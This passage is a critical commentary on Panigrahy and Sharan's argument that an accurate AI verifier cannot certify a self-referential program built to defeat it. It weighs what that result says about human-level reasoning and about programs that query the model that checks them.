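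The same standard would disqualify people. Suppose *G* consults a mathematician instead of *A*, and runs forever if she answers that it stops. If she is always accurate, she can't give that answer, although colleagues who trust her can see that *G* stops, and so can an AI. By this standard, she falls short of human-level reasoning only because her colleagues trust her. Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't claim human reasoning is superior, only that people who trust an accurate system can solve some problems that it can't. That is a much weaker conclusion than the phrase "human-level reasoning" suggests.

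Because *A* fails by answering "don't know" rather than by passing a faulty program, the result gives no reason to distrust the programs *A* certifies. Another system can certify *G*, since *G* was designed to defeat only *A*. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that retraining *A* to handle *G* produces a new system with its own version of *G*. They also accept that an accurate system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

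They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that query the system judging them may become less far-fetched as AI becomes more general. A payroll program might well query model B about how to treat an unusual payslip, and B might later have to review that program. This would usually be harmless, because the program isn't built to do the opposite of whatever B predicts. A company that wants to be sure can bar programs from querying the model that checks them.
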